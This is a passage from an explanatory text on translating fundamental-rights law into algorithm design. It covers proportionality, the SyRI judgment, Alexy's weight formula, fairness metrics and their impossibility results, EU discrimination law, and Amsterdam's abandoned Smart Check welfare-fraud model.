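| Suitability | Does the model help inspectors to find overpayments? | Its results in this city, compared with the inspectors' own choices |
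| Necessity | Would a gentler method find or prevent as many? | What random checks or a clearer application form would achieve |
| Balancing | Do the gains justify the harm to applicants? | How many people the city investigates wrongly, and how long they wait for money |

Much of the last column is unknown at the design stage, and some of it concerns things outside the software. If the city introduces a clearer form that prevents most mistakes, the model may no longer be necessary, even if its code stays the same. A specification that lists only properties of the model cannot cover this, so the city would have to repeat the test as circumstances change.

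### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch court applied a test of this kind to a system much like the city's. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) concerns Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, with which the Dutch government searched linked public records for signs of benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Several civil society groups and two private individuals sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. A SyRI project worked as follows:

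1. Two or more public bodies, such as a city and the tax authority, asked the minister for social affairs to run a project.
2. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes, linked the files and compared them with a risk model. The model awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for indicators that rarely occur. A total above a fixed cut-off was a potential hit.
3. The agency decoded the hits, and analysts at a government inspectorate chose the people who deserved investigation.
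4. The minister sent risk reports about them to the participating bodies and could keep each report for up to two years.

The court decided the case under Article 8 of the European Convention, which protects private life, so it did not apply Article 52 of the Charter directly. Like Article 52, Article 8 requires any limit on the right to have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and strike a fair balance. The court also drew on principles of EU data protection law, especially transparency, purpose limitation (using data only for a stated purpose) and data minimisation (using no more data than necessary).

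The government won the first part of the argument. Both sides agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, and the court accepted that the need was pressing, citing the state's uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants proposed demanding more proof when people apply as a gentler alternative, but the court found too few facts to show that this would be enough. It also ruled that the government did not have to prove SyRI's effectiveness beforehand.

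SyRI failed at the balancing step largely because the court could not check how the system worked. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. It said the model was a simple decision tree that the inspectorate had validated, but gave the court no way to verify either claim. The state had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. The court saw a risk that the model linked fraud to poverty or an immigrant background, and could not tell whether the safeguards prevented this. Analysts reviewed the hits, but this did not reassure the court because how they made the final selection was also secret.

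The amount of data also counted against the state. The law allowed 17 categories, including tax, debts, housing, education, pensions and fines, and the court found it hard to imagine "any type of personal data that is not eligible". Each public body judged whether its own files were necessary, and no independent party reviewed the combination in advance. People did not automatically learn that a risk report about them existed.

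The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. According to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued, the government did not appeal.

A designer can draw requirements from the judgment, such as explaining the indicators, informing people, using fewer data fields and obtaining an independent review, but the judgment does not contain a checklist. The court considered the defects together and did not decide how many categories of data would have been acceptable or whether one more safeguard would have made the system lawful. It found risk profiles lawful in principle and distinguished SyRI from earlier Dutch cases, in which authorities had compared a limited set of data using objective criteria. A city using six categories of data in its model would still have to guess whether the model is lawful.

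### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy tried to show exactly what a court does when it balances. He distinguishes rules, which people either follow or break, from principles, which he calls optimisation requirements. A principle requires people to realise something as fully as the facts and competing principles allow. In his theory, constitutional rights have the character of principles. When some harm is unavoidable, his "law of balancing" applies: the greater the harm to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

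The weight formula expresses this as a fraction:

Wᵢ,ⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) ÷ (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

In the benefits case, *i* could be the applicants' privacy and *j* the protection of public money.

| Term | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Wᵢ,ⱼ | Concrete weight of principle *i* against principle *j* in this case | Above 1, *i* prevails; below 1, *j* prevails; at 1, they tie |
| Iᵢ | How seriously the measure interferes with *i* | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
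| Iⱼ | How seriously *j* would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| Wᵢ, Wⱼ | Abstract weight of each principle, regardless of the case | Same scale; equal weights cancel out |
| Rᵢ, Rⱼ | Reliability of the factual assumptions on each side | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |

Suppose the model reads applicants' tax, debt and housing records without telling them. The city's lawyer grades the interference with privacy as serious (4) and the facts about it as reliable (1), because the software certainly reads those records. She grades the aim of saving money as moderate (2), and the assumption that the model finds more overpayments than random checks as plausible but untested (1/2). With equal abstract weights, the result is (4 × 1) ÷ (2 × 1/2) = 4, so privacy prevails and the city may not use the model.

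The head of the benefits office disagrees, arguing that overpayments endanger the whole scheme, which makes the aim serious (4). He also presents a careful trial in which the model did better than random checks (1). The result is now (4 × 1) ÷ (4 × 1) = 1, a tie. Either change alone would have given 2, and privacy would still have prevailed. The trial is new evidence, but the other change is a different opinion about how much the money matters. The formula makes it easy to see which inputs they disagree about, but not who is right.

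When balancing ends in a tie, Alexy leaves the state, especially the legislature, free to choose. A software company does not get this freedom, so the city would need a political decision before it ordered the model.

The formula can also show what a court must have assumed. When Germany's constitutional court upheld the ban on cannabis, it considered the legislature's factual assumptions merely plausible (1/2). Even if the danger to public health was serious (4), the public health side of the fraction could not exceed 2. The court must therefore have regarded the interference with personal liberty as moderate at most.

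The SyRI case shows a problem with the formula's reliability terms. Alexy holds that uncertainty weakens whichever side relies on the uncertain assumption. If the state hides its model, the claimants cannot prove that it discriminates, so Rᵢ falls from 1 to 1/2 and the right loses half its weight. Secrecy would then help the state, whereas The Hague District Court counted it against the state. A defender of the formula could answer that being profiled by a secret model is itself a serious interference, and that nobody doubts the secrecy. That answer probably works, but someone has to notice the problem and describe the interference properly before calculating.

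### Objections to balancing

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that no rational standards exist for balancing, so that "weighing takes place either arbitrarily or unreflectively", by habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink also considered balancing ultimately subjective. Alexy replies with cases in which courts gave good reasons for their grades. In one, the satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and later a "cripple", and a court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The constitutional court considered the order a serious interference with free expression. It found that the first insult did the officer at most moderate harm, because the magazine had given other people similar joke titles, and ruled the damages for that insult disproportionate. It found the second insult seriously humiliating and let those damages stand.

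The court gave reasons for each grade, so "arbitrary" is too strong. But Alexy himself accepts that people can dispute whether "born murderer" was only a moderate harm. When good reasons support more than one grade, a panel of judges can settle the matter by voting, but engineers who need a single value for a specification have no equivalent procedure.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, objected to weighing itself and described rights as trumps, which normally defeat arguments about the general welfare. On this view, a city could not justify treating some applicants unfairly by pointing to the money it saved for everyone else. Alexy's scale gives rights some of this protection, because the numbers double at each grade. On his finer scale of nine grades, life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub gives freedom a weight of 256. But a sufficiently important aim can still outweigh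 almost any right. Article 52(1) is closer to Alexy for most rights, since it allows limits for objectives of general interest, but closer to Dworkin for the essence of a right.

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* distinguishes critics who think that balancing binds the state too little from those who think that it binds the state too much. Alexy answers the second group by pointing to ties, which leave the legislature room to decide. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* objects that his theory does not describe how courts review legislation. This objection matters for the city because its model, unlike a dispute between one magazine and one officer, would affect thousands of applicants at once.

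A further objection is that privacy and money have no common unit. The legal scholar Alexander Aleinikoff raised this problem of incommensurability in 1987. Alexy replies that courts compare the two indirectly, by grading how important each is under the constitution on a rough scale such as light, moderate and serious. The constitution gives them a shared point of view. This reply is convincing when the grades are far apart, as with health warnings on cigarettes, which burden tobacco companies lightly and prevent serious illness. It helps less in close cases, where people who share the constitution still read it differently. The dispute continues over David Duarte's version of the formula. *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* argues that his version brings the problem back in full, while his reply, *A Propósito de una fórmula pura*, defends rational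 comparison with tables of gains and losses.

Thomas Riehm finds the construction of Alexy's scale opaque and the arithmetic unsound. The choice of scale can change the result. If a serious interference on plausible facts meets a moderate aim on reliable facts, Alexy's scale gives (4 × 1/2) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a tie. With grades of 1, 2 and 3, the same judgements give 0.75, so the aim outweighs the right. Critics also question the role of the abstract weights. *Abstract Weight Revisited*, by García-Yzaguirre, defends them as a real priority between two principles, though one that can give way to other considerations.

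Alexy treats each number in the formula as shorthand for a statement, such as "this interference is serious", that someone must justify. He considers an exact scale from 0 to 1 impossible in law. Kai Möller objected that deciding how far a right should extend takes moral argument. Alexy agreed, and described the formula as a structure for such argument.

Ralf Poscher suggested a guaranteed minimum for each right as an alternative to balancing. Engineers would find this much easier, because a supplier can program a minimum, such as a requirement that every applicant receives a reason and can reach an official. Alexy rejects it as a replacement for balancing, because it would permit a serious interference for a trivial reason as long as the minimum was met. The Court of Justice took a similar position in *Digital Rights Ireland*, where it invalidated the directive even though the essence of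 the rights was intact. Minimums are still useful in a specification, but meeting them all does not make a system proportionate.

### Legal rules in software

Researchers in computer science and law have developed several ways to represent legal norms so that software can reason with them. Defeasible logic allows an exception to remove an earlier conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never does. A program might conclude that the city may read an applicant's records, withdraw that conclusion when a record concerns health, and restore it when the applicant claims a disability benefit. Deontic logic adds symbols for what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, so a program can represent a duty to inform an applicant alongside the fact that nobody informed her, and report a breach. An ontology is a structured vocabulary that defines concepts and the relations between them.

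*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) combines defeasible reasoning with balancing for the purposes of the Act. It treats a right as a rule that holds by default and each justified limit as an exception. Balancing two rights also produces a general rule for similar cases, which a program could apply. The analysis begins with the system's purpose and the situations in which people will use it. For each situation, the assessors describe its features, list the relevant duties and rights, decide which rights the system promotes or demotes, and rank the rights if they conflict. A program can then reason about the result.

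One of their examples is an AI system that allocates scholarships. If it asks for students' consent and stores little data, it promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. If it selects by low income without consent, it promotes social assistance but demotes privacy. If it selects by academic record without consent, it promotes merit and demotes privacy. Merit is not a Charter right, so the assessors' choice of what to list already affects the answer.

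The framework includes a score in which a right in position *x* in a ranking of *y* rights counts for *y* ÷ *x*. The score adds up the rights that the assessors' rules adopt and subtracts those that the system demotes. Suppose the benefits model uses only permitted fields, but the city never mentions the model's score in its letters. The assessors decide that the system protects privacy but demotes the right to an effective remedy. If they rank the remedy first, privacy adds 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and the remedy subtracts 2 ÷ 1 = 2, for a total of −1. If they rank privacy first, the total for the same system is 2 − 1 = +1.

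Another weakness is that the rule for choosing between rights does not test whether demoting a right is necessary. If a system demotes the first right in the ranking, the rule selects the next one. In an example about a pandemic, a developer trains a system on patients' data without consent. Privacy ranks first, but because the system demotes it, the rule selects public health instead. The framework handles necessity elsewhere, in the balancing that people do beforehand and in a search for the set of situations with the best score. But the search covers only situations that somebody has listed, so it would not find an unlisted alternative, such as replacing the benefits model with a clearer application form.

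| Method | What it can represent | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible logic | Rules, exceptions and priorities between conflicting rules | The exceptions and the order of priority |
| Deontic logic | Duties, permissions, prohibitions and breaches | A judgement on whether the facts breach a vague duty |
| Ontology of rights | Links between concepts, such as a data field and the right to privacy | The definitions, including a choice between rival ones |
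| Ferrigno and colleagues' framework | Effects of a system on several rights in different situations | The list of rights, the effects on each and the ranking |

Ferrigno and colleagues present their work as a conceptual foundation and leave the complete formal model and the algorithms for later. Their approach still suits a system that the city will run for years, because defeasible conclusions can change with the evidence. Software could record that the city may use its model, and withdraw that permission if an audit finds serious bias. Someone must first decide how to measure bias and how much of it is serious.

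## Which definition of fairness should a system meet?

Engineers have formalised non-discrimination further than any other Charter right. Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and a program can check whether a model meets most of them from a table of its results. A city could write one into its contract and test whether the benefits model complies. It has to choose carefully, because a model that satisfies one definition often violates another, and none matches the test a court would apply.

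### Demographic parity, error rates and predictive value

The most common definitions start from four counts. The model either flags an application or lets it pass, and the application either contains an overpayment (a true case) or does not, which gives correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correct passes. Let F = 1 if the model flags an application, Y = 1 if it is a true case, and A stand for the applicant's group. P(F = 1 | A = 1) is the share of group 1 that the model flags.

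- Demographic parity: the model flags the same share of each group, so P(F = 1 | A = 1) = P(F = 1 | A = 2).
- Equal error rates: the model flags the same share of innocent people in each group, so P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, A = 2). It also misses the same share of true cases, so P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A = 1) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, A = 2).
- Equal predictive value: a flag is equally likely to be right in each group, so P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A = 1) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, A = 2).

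An applicant who has done nothing wrong will care most about the false positive rate, the share of innocent people the model flags. An inspector will care more about predictive value, because a low value means many pointless visits. Residents who distrust the city's records may prefer demographic parity, the only one of these definitions that does not depend on who was recorded as a true case.

Other definitions compare individuals. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012 that a system should treat similar people similarly, which requires a measure of how similar two applicants are. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed that a decision should be the same as it would have been if the person had belonged to another group. To apply this definition, developers need a theory of how, say, ethnicity affects someone's income and address. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) catalogues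 such definitions with the choices and assumptions behind them.

### The impossibility results

The conflict between definitions became widely known through COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company that sold the software, replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both could be right, because ProPublica was comparing error rates and Northpointe was comparing predictive value.

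The same thing can happen with a benefits model. Suppose it scores two groups of 1,000 applicants each. In both groups, it flags 80% of the true cases, and 80% of the applicants it flags are true cases.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
| True cases found | 400 | 160 |
| Flags in total | 500 | 200 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 800 |
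| Share of innocent people flagged | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group 1 is four times as likely to face an investigation, although the model is equally good at finding cases in both groups and its flags are equally reliable. Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Let *p* be the share of true cases in a group, PPV the predictive value, FNR the share of true cases that the model misses, and FPR the false positive rate. Correct flags make up *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the innocent share of the group, 1 − *p*, gives:

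FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group 1 and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group 2. The groups differ only in the first factor, which depends on how common true cases are. When that factor differs, groups with equal predictive value and an equal share of missed cases must have different false positive rates.

An engineer can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. If the model also flagged 20% of the innocent people in group 2, 160 of its 320 flags in that group would be wrong. Demographic parity involves a different trade-off. If the city flagged 350 people in each group, even a model that made no avoidable mistakes would miss 150 true cases in group 1 and flag 150 innocent people in group 2.

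Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They required calibration, which means that among people with a score of 0.3 in either group, 30% are true cases. They also required the average score of innocent people, *x*, and the average score of true cases, *y*, to be the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to its number of true cases, so (1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, where *p* is the share of true cases in the group. In group 1, where *p* = 0.5, this simplifies to *x* = 1 − *y*, and in group 2, where *p* = 0.2, to *x* = (1 − *y*) ÷ 4. Both equations hold only if *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means the model gives every innocent person a 0 and every true case a 1.

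### When the conflict disappears or shrinks

Both results hold only when true cases are more common in one group than in the other and the model makes mistakes. A perfect model would have equal error rates and equal predictive value, but it would still flag 500 people in group 1 and 200 in group 2. If the groups had equal shares of true cases, all the definitions could hold at once.

These shares are based on recorded cases. If inspectors had searched harder in group 1, or had more often recorded honest mistakes there as violations, the 500 cases would partly reflect how the inspectors behaved. The arithmetic would still hold for the records, but some of the conflict might disappear if the city could count true cases accurately. It could learn more by investigating a random sample of applicants from both groups, though this would mean investigating more people who have done nothing wrong.

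The results also concern exact equality, and a city may accept a small gap. If true cases made up 22% of one group and 20% of the other, the same model would flag 5.6% and 5% of innocent people. Better predictions also narrow the gap. With 500 and 200 true cases, a model that found 95% of them and was right in 95% of its flags would flag 5% and 1.25% of innocent people. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would fall from 15 percentage points to less than 4. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the groups have nearly the same share of true cases or the predictions are nearly perfect.

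The city could also keep its model and set a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose a stricter cut-off in group 1 finds 350 true cases and wrongly flags 50 people, while a looser one in group 2 finds 170 and wrongly flags 64. The model now flags 10% of innocent people in group 1 and 8% in group 2, but it finds 70% of the true cases in group 1 and 85% in group 2. Its flags are right 87.5% of the time in group 1 and only 73% in group 2. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues showed in 2017 that engineers can combine calibration with equality in one type of error, but that this in effect means replacing some people's predictions at random. An applicant might reasonably object to being investigated because of that random choice. She might also object to a cut-off that depended on her ethnic origin, and discrimination law would probably support her.

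### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as adding points to the scores of applicants of Turkish origin. Indirect discrimination arises when an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Adding points for sending money abroad might be an example.

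The city's possible defences depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. It can justify indirect discrimination if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, much as in the proportionality test. The law allows direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, and saving inspectors' time is not one of them. An accurate model could therefore help to justify a neutral criterion, but would hardly ever excuse using ethnic origin itself.

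The protection also depends on the characteristic and the setting. Article 21 of the Charter prohibits discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, ethnic origin, religion, disability or age, so its list is open. The directives, which also bind private companies, are narrower. Of the four compared in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020), only the Racial Equality Directive covers the whole welfare system. The gender rules cover social security but not the rest of welfare, and the directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation applies only to employment. Many member states go further in their own laws. The Racial Equality Directive also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, so a supplier that measures fairness by nationality because the city holds that data is not measuring exactly what the directive protects.

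A person who claims indirect discrimination must show that a particular harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then shifts to the city, which must refute the claim or justify the practice.

### Why the legal test resists automation

None of these steps relies on a fixed number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell call this approach "contextual equality" because judges decide case by case whom to compare, how large a difference matters and what evidence counts. In *Voß*, the Court of Justice rejected figures showing that women did most part-time work in Berlin, because the disputed rule applied to all of Germany. In *Schnorbus*, it found without statistics that preferring job applicants who had done military service disadvantaged women, since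 Germany conscripted only men.

In *Seymour-Smith*, a British rule let employees complain of unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. The Court said that the best approach was to compare the proportions of men who could and could not meet the requirement with the same proportions for women. Wachter and colleagues call this comparison the Court's "gold standard", but find that the Court often does not use it. In *Gerster*, it relied on the fact that women made up 87% of part-time staff in the Bavarian civil service. In *Bilka*, it looked only at the part-time workers whom a company had excluded from its pension scheme, although the company had pointed out that women made up 72% of its workforce and received 81.3% of the pensions.

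In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court noted that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the requirement, and considered the difference too small to indicate indirect discrimination. Women were 11% less likely than men to qualify. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed to qualify, so women were 38% more likely to be without protection. A program that flagged differences of 20% or more would flag this one if it compared the failure rates, but not if it compared the qualification rates.

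Wachter and colleagues consider this flexibility intentional, and valuable because a fixed metric would "freeze" one interpretation in code and shift power from judges to developers. They also acknowledge the risk that, without a common measure, a developer can pick whichever metric makes its system look best.

They are also concerned that victims may never notice the discrimination. If an airline hires only pilots above a certain height, a rejected woman knows the rule and can compare the heights of women and men. A benefit applicant does not know which of her details raised her score, or how the model scored everybody else. She may also be unable to get the data, since the Court ruled in *Kelly* and *Meister* that an organisation need not hand over other applicants' files to help someone prove discrimination. Judges have long relied on intuition to recognise a suspicious rule, but intuition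 is of little help when a model combines fifteen harmless-looking data fields.

### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that everyone report one baseline statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and leave its interpretation to the courts. To calculate it, an analyst first compares a group's share of the people who received the bad outcome with its share of those who received the good one. In the example above, group 1 makes up 500 of the 700 people flagged (71%) but 500 of the 1,300 people not flagged (38%). The analyst then repeats the comparison among people who share a characteristic that may legitimately explain the difference, which is what makes the statistic "conditional".

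Suppose the model pays attention to irregular income, because people whose pay changes every week often report it wrongly:

| | Irregular income | Regular income |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group 1 | 480 of 800 | 20 of 200 |
| Flagged in group 2 | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 |
| Group 1's share of those flagged | 80% | 20% |
| Group 1's share of those not flagged | 80% | 20% |

Within each column, the disparity is zero, so the whole difference between the groups arises because more people in group 1 have irregular income. The legal question for a judge is then whether irregular income justifies so many more investigations in group 1, or whether the city could prevent the mistakes with a better form.

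The statistic is useful because it makes both sides argue about the same table. But someone has to choose which characteristics to condition on, and a supplier that conditions on enough of them can make almost any disparity disappear. The statistic compares who gets flagged, so it does not show whether flags are wrong more often in one group. It also requires the city to know each applicant's group, and cities often hold no data on ethnic origin, partly because data protection law discourages collecting it. The Act allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions.

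Other scholars question how well any metric fits the law. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Hilde Weerts and colleagues compare the reasoning behind fairness metrics with that of the Court of Justice. They find that both often leave moral assumptions unstated. Their subtitle, "Why the Law is not a Decision Tree", shows that they agree with Wachter and colleagues about automation.

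In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth challenge the assumption that biased algorithms mostly discriminate indirectly. They argue that some discriminate directly, for example when a model relies on a feature inseparable from a protected characteristic. If courts agree, a supplier could not defend such a model by proving it is accurate, and finding out what the model had learned would matter more than a table of disparities between groups. JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the AI standards, has a draft standard on bias, but a court would not have to accept the standard's measures as the legal test.

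### Metrics that preserve or challenge inequality

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) sorts fairness metrics by whether a model that reproduced its data perfectly would always pass them. Such a model would make no errors when measured against that data, so it would pass any test based on error rates or predictive value. The paper calls these metrics "bias preserving" because they treat the existing situation as correct. It calls demographic parity and conditional demographic disparity "bias transforming" because a perfect copy of an unequal situation can fail them.

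They argue that EU law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing disadvantage as well as not adding to it. An organisation should therefore have to justify using a bias-preserving metric where there has been past discrimination. The argument is strong when the data record past decisions, such as whom an employer promoted. It is also strong for the city if inspectors have treated one group more harshly, because a model could then have equal error rates and still repeat the inspectors' prejudice.

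The argument for demographic parity is weaker if the records are accurate. An employer that achieves parity gives jobs to people who would otherwise have missed out, but a city could achieve it by investigating more innocent people in group 2, which would help nobody in group 1. If one group makes more mistakes because the form is only available in Dutch, translating the form would help that group far more than flagging both groups at the same rate.

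### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had to make these choices for a system almost identical to the model described above. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) to select welfare applications for investigation. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports, the magazine MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the system in 2025. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the journalists wrote tests for the model, and city officials ran them and returned the totals, so the journalists did not see personal data. The city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures exactly, so small differences in the results deserve some caution.

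Caseworkers already checked each application and sent doubtful ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since people who receive too much must repay the excess. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases and avoid bias. It expected to spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

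The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 characteristics, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people can follow, and left out gender, nationality and age. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) had warned that biases often come from such sensitive data.

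### The definition Amsterdam chose

Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share across groups. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* defines this as the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in the group. The city reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so groups should bear that burden equally. It rejected equal predictive value because it considered that measure too focused on efficiency.

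Results for the first version of the model show how much depended on this decision:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's choice) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of innocent applicants | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

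The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The figures also imply that about 60% of non-Dutch and 47% of Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, and this kind of difference makes the definitions conflict.

In the table, the gap is 4 percentage points by the city's measure but 18 points among innocent people. The city's measure divides by the whole group, which makes the burden look lighter in a group with fewer innocent members. For a model that sends inspectors to people's homes, the false positive rate seems the better choice, because it measures the risk to an applicant who has done nothing wrong. But calculating it requires the city to know who has done nothing wrong, and the city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement.

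### Consultation with welfare recipients

The city presented the plan in late 2021 to its Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected to variables such as year of birth, to the lack of democratic control, and to using so much personal data to find a small number of irregularities. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), republished from MIT Technology Review, quotes the letter in which the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3% and called the algorithm "disproportionate".

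The developers removed age and several other variables but continued with the project. The council had objected to having the system at all, but the city treated the objection as feedback on the design. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. The elected city council learned of it only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot.

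### Bias before and after correction

In May 2022, the city tested the first model on about eleven months of applications. Staff rechecked the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. Although the model did not use nationality or gender, it was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch people, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

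The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers changed how much each past investigation counted in training. Cases worth investigating counted less if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if they had a Western one. For cases with nothing to investigate, the developers did the reverse. The trained model still did not use nationality as an input. This avoids separate cut-offs, though lawyers could still dispute whether using nationality in training is compatible with equal treatment.

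The correction worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model also appeared to be 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in predictive value between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Lighthouse Reports call such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. This overstates the impossibility results, which rule out perfect equality on every measure at once but do not prevent a more accurate model from narrowing one gap without widening another.

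Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal averages can hide unfairness to smaller groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch men and 20 of 100 migrant women, but no Dutch women and no migrant men. The rate of wrong flags is then the same for men and women, and for Dutch people and migrants, even though every wrongly flagged migrant is a woman. The city could check more combinations of characteristics, but each group would contain fewer people, so the figures would be less reliable.

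### The pilot and the decision to stop

The city used the corrected model on real applications in 2023, from April to August by its own account. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), a Dutch article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Applicants could opt out, but none did. Staff went through a checklist before sending a flagged application for investigation.

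The bias returned, but against the opposite groups. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Chance may explain part of this. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a gap of 22% would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 men. An unbiased model would then produce a gap at least that large in roughly one pilot in eight.

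Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. The journalists found that it flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications worth investigating. The city's evaluation, according to openresearch.amsterdam, found that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags. Çapkurt also reports that it selected more effectively. The sources disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications alongside the model, and without that comparison neither conclusion is reliable. The journalists offer a plausible reason for the many flags. More than half of the training cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7%, so a cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low. The city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that would not have explained the reversed bias.

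In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project team had asked for about one more year, but could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. Groot Wassink later said that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city council supported his decision in April 2024. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but could not give an exact total because existing staff had done much of the work.

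The city had set the condition that it could rule out unwanted discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt, vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, objects that nobody can do this and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. A test of 1,582 applications could not have met the condition. A limit agreed in advance, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates, along with the number of applications needed to measure it, would have given the team a test it could pass or fail.

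The caseworkers never had to meet that condition. When the pilot ended, Amsterdam went back to the manual process, which the city's own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its caseworkers and has postponed it several times. De Zwart suggested using the technology instead to find people who are entitled to benefits but have never applied.

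## Why is it hard to choose which values to optimise for?

Amsterdam's team argued mainly about fairness and which statistic should represent it. A city that buys a benefits model also cares about privacy, public money and paying people on time, and more of one often means less of another. Someone has to decide how much of each to give up, because these trade-offs must be specified in the objective function. Four separate problems make this difficult: engineers can measure most values only indirectly, there may be no correct set of weights, the people concerned disagree, and values change while a system is in use. Solving one problem does not solve the others. With better data, for example, the city would still have to decide how much privacy is worth, and a fair vote would not correct a misleading measurement.

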